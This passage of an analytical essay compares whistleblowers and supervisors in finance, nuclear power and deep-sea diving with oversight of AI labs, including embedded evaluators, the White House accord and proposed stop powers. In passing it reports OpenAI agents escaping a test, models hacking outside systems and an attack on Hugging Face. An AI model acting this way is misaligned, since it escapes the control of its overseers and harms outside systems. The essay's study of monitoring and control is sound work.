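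Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where they could not earn such a reward. Many employees in those other industries probably know about frauds and don't report them.

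The study leaves out frauds that stayed hidden and employees whose bosses listened and fixed the problem, so its 82% figure overstates the danger of complaining in general. The comparison with healthcare is more useful but hard to apply to AI, because a lab that lawfully puts the public at risk owes the government no money for a whistleblower to share.

### OceanGate

David Lochridge ran marine operations at OceanGate, an American company building a submersible, later named Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he inspected the vessel and reported his concerns in writing. Its hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual choice for such depths, and nobody had properly scanned it for flaws. The viewport's maker had certified it to only 1,300 metres, while the Titanic lies at about 3,800. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors that detected the sound of cracking,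 and Lochridge objected that they might give a warning only milliseconds before the hull collapsed.

OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against workers, and the company sued him for revealing confidential information. By the end of the year the agency had still not finished investigating, and he settled with the company and dropped his complaint. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four others.

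The US Coast Guard concluded in August 2025 that the accident was preventable. It found that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It also called the slow handling of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity for the government to step in early.

In 2019 OceanGate found a crack in the hull Lochridge had inspected and built a new one, which later failed. His specific findings therefore did not predict the accident, but his broader complaint applied to the new hull too, because OceanGate still refused to have an independent body certify the vessel. Lochridge had reported his concerns to his employer in writing and then to the government, and a faster agency would have had more than five years to act.

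### Who is left

Resignations over safety also leave a company with a smaller share of worried staff. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 staff are worried about safety and half of those 30 quit. Fifteen worried people remain among 85, so the worried share falls from 30% to 18%. If half of the remaining worriers quit the following year, it falls to about 10%. Fewer people are then willing to sign a petition or question a release. Bénabou's reasoning about groups also implies that those who remain find it easier to deny a problem when most of their colleagues deny it.

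Something like this happened on OpenAI's safety teams. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April, estimated that the staff working on the dangers of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 people to 16. He also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on those dangers, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish.

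Alexander describes how Dario Amodei led a pro-safety faction inside OpenAI against the business-minded faction of its president, Greg Brockman, and usually lost. Amodei and several allies left over safety at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure removed much of the opposition inside OpenAI and gave it a competitor. In an ordinary market, starting a competitor would help, because the old company would have to improve or lose customers, but it can make things worse when competition is itself part of the danger.

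Anthropic may still have been worth founding. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) is highly critical of the company but believes it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. People who leave over safety also don't have to start a rival company. Paul Christiano, one of the two members of OpenAI's safety team in 2017, left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit for alignment research.

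### Kokotajlo's refusal

Companies can also penalise former employees for speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

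These terms had hidden the critics from one another as well as from the public. An employee who saw ten colleagues leave without explanation could not tell whether they were frightened or had found better jobs. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs asked the companies to give up such agreements, set up anonymous channels for warnings, and let staff go public if those channels failed.

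### Coxon, Hubinger and Benton

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

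He left two months before he would have owned any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the reporter, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it does not make his forecast more accurate.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Neither led to a comparable political response. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

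Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Since February the American public had turned against data centres, and by September 64% thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. He adds that people can find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. If he is right, the next person to resign cannot count on the same attention.

Coxon also had help from people who had not resigned in protest. The day after his post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. He added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports. Hubinger's support made Coxon's resignation more effective because he had stayed at the company. A company can dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled or uninformed,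 but it is much harder to dismiss the person who runs the relevant research.

Hubinger also keeps his research team and his access to unreleased models. He faces the risk Thomson described. If everyone at Anthropic expects him to say alarming things, his statements may stop affecting what the company does. Amodei published his call for pacing three days after Hubinger's post, but he may well have been drafting it before either man wrote anything.

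Joe Benton found a middle way when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public will not support slowing AI down while it cannot see what happens inside the labs. At METR he should see more than an ordinary outsider without depending on a lab for his pay. But he will have no say over releases, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report on its research speed.

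### Robinson and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

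Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for these changes. But he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider them, and he concluded that the pressure would have to come from outside. The pace of launches left him little time to object, even though nobody had to silence him.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also promised better security in its testing environments, more outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. These are real improvements, but most respond to the attack on Hugging Face, so they fit Robinson's description of a company that learns from its failures.

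Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the two events, but dismissals like these might still make colleagues more careful about what they say. People who speak out after leaving also face attacks. Johnston describes long threads that claimed to expose former employees who warn about AI, and tabloid articles that looked planted.

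### The letter on pacing

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing together protected them, since no lab could punish hundreds of its own staff without seriously harming itself.

Signing the letter probably took little courage, though. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too, so employees were often agreeing with their bosses. It was addressed to the government and, at least in Lichtenberg's account, contained no threat to the companies. The most successful use of voice in the industry's history did include a threat, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff said in November 2023 that they might leave for Microsoft. The board took Sam Altman back within days.

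Worried employees could try something similar by pledging to resign if, say, 300 colleagues pledged the same. Nobody would have to leave alone, and the lab would keep its worried staff for as long as it took the threat seriously. If the lab ignored the threat, they would have to resign, and it would lose most of them at once.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell their superiors, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. These measures might have helped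 someone in Lochridge's position.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Unlike the Californian law, it can protect people who go to the press if the authorities do nothing.

Coxon would probably have gained little from either law. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and his job was to train models. He also addressed the public rather than an official. More importantly, he objected to a strategy that Anthropic describes openly, and did not reveal a hidden danger or accuse the company of breaking a rule. Robinson objected to a culture. Whistleblower laws are much better suited to concealed facts, such as an unreported escape by an agent.

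### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio wrote to the industry's researchers on 8 October 2026, asking those who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He grants that staff have good reasons to stay, especially the information and resources they can use there. But he argues that safety work at the labs is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

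OpenAI's record supports him. The company promised its superintelligence safety team a fifth of its computing power but gave the team only 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further, arguing that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses building bigger models without solving the hard problems.

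Bengio also has something to gain. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". Anthropic's founders left a lab hoping to build AI more safely. Unlike Anthropic, LawZero has no shareholders, which is an important difference, but OpenAI also had none at first.

The best argument for staying is that governments may never arrange a pause. In that case, as Mowshowitz summarises Scott Alexander's view, a large share of the remaining good outcomes would depend on what the leading labs do just before AI becomes too powerful to control. Alexander fears that telling every worried person to quit would ruin this fallback and also make a pause less likely. His argument applies Hirschman's case for the timid official to AI. Mowshowitz considers the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point, but expects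 that a moderate number of resignations would probably help even without a pause.

Vitalik Buterin suggests that in most conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right. Two rival labs could therefore both accept Alexander's argument and race each other, each believing it is right to do so. The fallback also requires a lab with time to spare, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters.

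The number of safety researchers who stay at the labs is weak evidence that staying is right, because their careers would push them towards staying even if leaving did more good. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) points out that the field's largest funder has favoured working with the labs, and that young researchers badly want mentors there and hesitate to criticise them.

Better evidence would come from what happens after people object or resign:

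| Question | Favours staying | Favours leaving |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when staff object to a release? | The lab often delays or changes it | The release goes ahead unchanged |
| How long a lead will the most careful lab have? | Many months | A few weeks |
| Who fills the jobs of those who leave? | Less careful people, just as skilled | Nobody as skilled, so the lab slows down |
| What do governments do after a resignation? | They lose interest | They pass binding rules |

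Labs could answer the question about objections by publishing how often staff have delayed a release. The evidence on governments is mixed so far. Three weeks after Coxon resigned, AI executives signed a pledge with President Trump on safety controls, but the pledge was not binding.

Whether someone should leave also depends on their job, which Bengio largely ignores in his appeal. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers who make models more capable and 100 who make them safer. Safety researchers are more likely to listen to Bengio, so suppose he persuades 30% of them and 3% of the others to resign. The lab loses 30 people from each group, and with them 3% of its capacity to go faster and 30% of its capacity for safety work. The resignations would do more harm than good unless the safety work was nearly worthless or they persuaded governments to act. The case for leaving is therefore strongest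 for people like Coxon, whose work made the models more powerful.

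## Insiders who did prevent harm, and the power to stop

Studying only disasters cannot show which mechanisms matter. Even if role conflict existed before every crash, it may also have existed in all the years and places without one. A better test is to compare insiders who failed with insiders in similar posts who succeeded.

### Burns and Volcker

Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, while high inflation took hold in America. In September 1979 he explained why in a lecture in Belgrade, *The Anguish of Central Banking*. He said the Fed could have ended the inflation at any time in the previous fifteen years by restricting the money supply until industry and finance felt the strain. It hadn't because it was itself caught up in the "philosophic and political currents" of the age. Americans had come to expect the government to keep people in work and solve more of their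 problems. A central bank that refused to go along would have caused a recession and frustrated the will of Congress. Burns concluded that it was "illusory" to expect central banks to end inflation.

Six days later Paul Volcker, who had been chairman for two months, set out to end it. The Fed stopped steering interest rates directly and instead limited the growth of the money supply, letting rates rise or fall as a result. The rate at which banks lend to one another overnight rose from about 11% to nearly 20%. Inflation fell from almost 15% in the spring of 1980 to about 3% in 1983.

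The Fed's high interest rates caused severe hardship. America had two recessions in three years, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, the highest since the 1930s. In protest, builders mailed pieces of wood to the Fed and farmers drove their tractors to its door. The high rates also helped push Mexico and other indebted countries into default.

Burns and Volcker worked under nearly the same law. Congress added stable prices to the Fed's goals in 1977, but alongside maximum employment, so Volcker had the same conflict of duties as Burns. Public opinion had changed more than the law, and Burns noted in his lecture that most Americans now ranked inflation as the country's biggest problem. President Carter appointed Volcker knowing that he favoured tighter money. President Nixon, by contrast, had wanted easy money before the 1972 election, and his aides had planted a false story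 that Burns was seeking a pay rise.

The change in opinion cannot be the whole explanation, because William Miller ran the Fed between Burns and Volcker, and inflation rose from under 7% to almost 12% in his 17 months. Christina and David Romer argued in 2004 that the chairmen's beliefs about the economy mattered most. For much of the 1970s, Burns blamed inflation on unions and other forces that he thought monetary policy could not overcome without doing too much harm to the economy, so he favoured wage and price controls. Volcker thought that monetary policy could bring inflation down despite those forces.

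Burns had also tried to curb inflation. He let interest rates rise to about 13% in 1974 but eased once unemployment climbed, and inflation later came back. Volcker also eased, in the summer of 1980, but he tightened again and persisted through a much worse recession. The new method helped him because officials could say they were controlling the money supply and the market was setting the painful interest rates.

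Inflation is also an unusually easy danger to prove. The government publishes the rate every month, and anyone who buys groceries can check it. Volcker ran no risk of a false alarm, and no rival central bank could take his customers while the Fed held back. The first three of the six steps in prevention were easy for him, though he needed courage for the fifth, which was using his power.

### Hirai at Onagawa

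The Onagawa nuclear plant stands on the same Japanese coast as Fukushima Daiichi, and was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had built it 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, and the tsunami then rose to about 13 metres, which left a margin of 80 centimetres. The reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant.

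Much of the credit usually goes to Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and former vice president of the company who sat on the committee that planned the plant from the late 1960s. Early estimates put the likely tsunami at only about 3 metres, and some colleagues thought 12 metres would be enough. Hirai knew the history of the region, including a great tsunami in the year 869, and pressed for 14.8 metres. He also wanted the cooling system to hold enough water for the minutes when the sea draws back before a wave. He died in 1986, 25 years before the extra height was needed.

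Timing made Hirai's task easier. Nothing had yet been built at Onagawa, so choosing a higher site added some expense but didn't require anyone to admit that an existing plant was unsafe. TEPCO could also have built higher in the 1960s, but it cut a bluff of about 35 metres down to 10 to reach solid rock and save on pumping seawater. By 2008 its executives had a working plant and a licence to protect, and possible lawsuits to worry about. Hirai had none of these concerns when he argued for higher ground, so there was less motive to believe that a lower site was safe.

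Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California compared the two companies in 2014 and credited Tohoku Electric's whole safety culture rather than one man. That is plausible, since a committee member without a vote succeeds only if others listen to him.

Luck also explains part of the difference in outcomes between Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, which people tend to attribute to character. The water at Fukushima Daiichi rose to about 14 metres, which would have just topped the lowered ground at Onagawa. Onagawa also kept one of its five outside power lines, though flooding through a seawater channel still disabled two emergency generators. Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant that TEPCO also ran, kept a power line too and avoided a meltdown.

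### Reddy and the Indian property boom

Y. V. Reddy was governor of the Reserve Bank of India from 2003 to September 2008. The bank sets interest rates and regulates lenders, so he had the combination of powers that Mervyn King lacked in London. Joe Nocera of The New York Times reported in December 2008 that Indian bankers had resented Reddy's restrictions during the boom but were now grateful for them. One banker told Nocera that Reddy assumed bankers would sin if given the chance.

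Reddy mostly made risky lending more expensive instead of banning it:

- He raised the "risk weight" on commercial property loans from 100% to 150%. Indian banks had to hold capital equal to 9% of their weighted loans, so a loan of 100 rupees now needed 13.5 rupees of capital instead of 9. If capital costs a bank ten percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra 4.5 rupees add 0.45 rupees to the yearly cost of the loan.
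- He made banks set aside 2% of such loans against losses even while borrowers were paying, up from 0.25%.
- He stopped banks from booking an immediate profit when they turned loans into securities and sold them. American lenders had been free to do so.
- He doubled the share of deposits that banks had to keep at the central bank, from 4.5% to 9%. His successor could release that money when credit froze in late 2008, and did.

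Reddy did not need to forecast a crash to do any of this, because he could point to how fast property lending was growing. If he was wrong, builders would have paid slightly too much for loans. He therefore risked little of his reputation on any one prediction, although his memoir, *Advice and Dissent* (2017), describes repeated disagreements with a finance minister who wanted faster growth.

His tools may not have mattered much. The state owned banks with about 70% of the industry's assets, and depositors trusted the government to support those banks. Indian mortgages were small compared with the economy, and banks held few of the American securities that brought down Western banks. Several other large developing countries also got through 2008 without a banking collapse. Indian banks later suffered badly from loans for power plants, roads and steel. Raghuram Rajan, who ran the Reserve Bank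 after Reddy, told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that many of those loans dated from 2006 to 2008, when Reddy was in charge. Reddy's restrictions may well have protected banks from property losses, but they did not stop banks from lending carelessly elsewhere.

### How little three cases prove

Volcker and Reddy each ran an institution with undisputed power, and Hirai had influence at one, but three cases are weak evidence that authority makes the difference. If half of all insiders had such authority, including half of those who fail, three successful insiders would all have it by chance one time in eight. A historian who checks ten such traits, each equally common and independent of the others, has a 74% chance of finding at least one that all three share by chance (1 − (7/8)¹⁰).

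The pairs are more useful than the list because they rule out some explanations. Authority was not enough, since Burns had Volcker's powers and TEPCO's executives could have chosen a higher site, as Tohoku Electric did. In each success, though, something had made action easier than it was for the insider who failed: the public had turned against inflation, the plant did not exist yet, or the tool cost a fraction of a percentage point. This pattern is only suggestive, since people remember these three men because things turned out well.

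### Outsiders inside the bank

Lab leaders have borrowed a remedy from finance, which is to put outsiders inside the company. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. American regulators had such supervisors inside the biggest banks before 2008, and they did not prevent the crisis.

In 2009 William Dudley, by then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to find out why. Beim, a former banker, interviewed about two dozen people involved in supervision. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, he described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. They tried to reach consensus on everything, which weakened critical findings. One of them said of his colleagues, "Within three weeks on the job,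 I saw the capture set in." Examiners depended on bankers for information and saw them every day, so they had a reason to stay friendly even without bribes or the prospect of future jobs. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were difficult to work with.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011. It sent her to Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and, she said, pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that pressing harder might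 discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

The New York Fed denied her account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a binding rule, so no court ruled on the disputed facts. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and journalists picked the excerpts. But the recordings fit what Beim's interviewees had told him two years before she arrived.

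Bank supervision seems to reduce ordinary risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) uses the fact that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of its supervisors' time. A bank that is among the largest in a district of small banks therefore gets more attention than a bank of the same size elsewhere. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier profits, and they did not grow more slowly. The three economists worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in that finding, but their method is good. It is much less certain that supervision helps with a rare catastrophe, because the same system missed 2008 and was slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

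### How far Anthropic's evaluators have got

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. The point is plainly right, although Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself.

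Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

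*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also uses Anthropic's programming tool more widely than any other customer. The fee alone is unlikely to sway Accenture's opinion, because even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to the firm, it would amount to $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. The wider relationship is harder to dismiss, since Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use the models it will judge.

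METR is a more independent choice than Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The announcement's conditions for evaluators include holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it for money. It is hard to see how Accenture fully meets the second condition. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from their employees, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

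EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them. It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

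For its November reviews, METR had a useful defence against this. It could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether a conclusion depended heavily on the redacted material.

The six evaluators also have a lot to watch, because Anthropic has around 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each evaluator. And METR has acknowledged some of the kind of deference that Beim found at the New York Fed. In its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that it had contested redactions only when it felt strongly about them, had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and each choice is reasonable on its own. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back will make many such choices, and most will favour its host.

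In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes as a partial remedy that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, rather than just a verdict. Outside scientists could then tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring the friendly one. She also doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to cleanly verify or refute.

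### Karpf's objection and the New York clearing house

Karpf rejects the comparison with banking, where supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Without that government power, he expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf also predicts that evaluators will leave to work for the companies they evaluate, because someone who does the same work as the person at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for that person's job.

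METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. That answers part of the objection, but most of the money at Anthropic is in shares. Its employees' options and share awards were worth more than $270 billion on the first day of trading, an average of roughly $51 million per employee. METR cannot match that, and evaluators who held Anthropic shares would no longer be independent.

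One reply to Karpf's main point comes from the history of banking. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that American banks were supervised before the country had a central bank. New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, which settled payments between them. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined that bank's books, published the findings, and could suspend or expel the bank. Supervision by statute later replaced this arrangement. On this view, legal supervision can begin as a voluntary scheme.

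However, the clearing house had two advantages that Anthropic's scheme lacks. Its examiners had power over a bank because expulsion could ruin it, and the other members had good reason to use that power because one bank's failure could start a run on them all. Even with these advantages, the clearing house did not prevent the panic of 1907, which spread through trust companies, lightly regulated lenders that mostly were not members. A voluntary group of careful AI labs would have the same weakness with any lab that declined to join.

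Karpf also accuses Amodei of asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was never quite fair, since the September essay called on governments to make other labs accept evaluators too, and the November one asks for a law. But nothing obliges Anthropic to keep its evaluators until such a law exists, so Karpf is right for now, and whether he remains right depends on Congress.

### The White House accord

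OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, while Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

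The government added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have a common standard, and each company will choose its own auditor. The deadlines still improve on a one-page promise, because by 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

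### The five principles

Amodei wants Congress to go further, and his November essay proposes five principles for a possible law. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep labs short of full recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily.

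The first three principles would mainly help outsiders see what a lab is doing. The last two could make a lab act against its will, which is a much bigger change. Enforcing a speed limit would also require a reliable way to measure speed, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that a company accused of exceeding a limit could dispute the measurement for months. A limit on the computing power used for research would be easier to enforce.

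Amodei also opposes two loopholes that critics of the industry might have expected him to leave open. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions, though he thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate.

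The arrangements differ most in who could halt something dangerous:

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can publish | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners inside large American banks | Examiners, nearly everything | Hardly anyone, since findings are confidential | The regulator, by law |
| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators, with employee-like access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
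| Accenture at Anthropic | Its evaluators, with no agreed standard of access | No agreed standard | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Auditors whom each company hires | Not settled | The company |
| A law on Amodei's five principles | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whoever Congress allows | Possibly a regulator, through the speed limits |

Bank examiners can get a bank stopped, but they cannot tell the public what they see. That secrecy makes some sense because a published warning can start a run. METR has no power to stop an AI lab, though it can tell the public a good deal about one. Publication is safer for AI labs because they have no depositors who might panic, and it is probably more useful too. METR's November review said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later Anthropic told investors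 that it had met its threshold, but gave its expectations about future models as the reason. It is not known whether the review hastened that admission.

### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. If the lab has never stopped anything, its answer should say so.

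Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, insiders could raise concerns, but the power to stop the work lay with executives who had a product to build.

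Rosenbacke and his co-authors list what bank supervisors have and Anthropic's evaluators lack: pay that the bank cannot withhold, a series of steps that escalate from asking a question to giving an order, and the power to take the final step. (Many banks do pay for their own supervision, but through compulsory fees.) They propose that labs pay into a pooled fund to support a supervisor inside each lab. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and could block training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a closed test environment.

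The timing of METR's work gives an early answer to the third question. Its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about 32 weeks of progress at the old speed in that time. Part of the delay was due to Anthropic, which did not publish the report under review until August. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long they took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it, and decide in advance which checks must be complete before the next big step.

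A stop power could backfire if it made a lab less open. Suppose evaluators notice 80% of serious problems, report 90% of those they notice, and the lab acts on half of the reports. The lab deals with 36% of its serious problems (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). If evaluators who can give orders get action on 90% of their reports, the figure rises to 65%. But if nervous staff start hiding things and evaluators notice only half of the problems, it falls to 41%. The worry is realistic. Segarra's colleague at the New York Fed raised it about Goldman, and American pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator because NASA cannot punish them. In this example the stop power still helps slightly, and protecting staff who talk to evaluators would help more.

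The person who holds the power may also be afraid to use it. If she halts an expensive training run and finds nothing wrong, she has raised a very expensive false alarm. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Stock exchanges deal with this by setting in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A lab and its supervisor could agree beforehand that any unexplained contact between a test agent and the outside internet stops the test. That rule would have applied at OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

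It would also be an easy place to start, because halting one test sets a lab back far less than delaying a model. Halting the test also removes a danger that the lab's own agents create, whatever its rivals do. A lab could use a contract to give an outsider the power to halt a test, without waiting for Congress or making an agreement with competitors that antitrust law might forbid.
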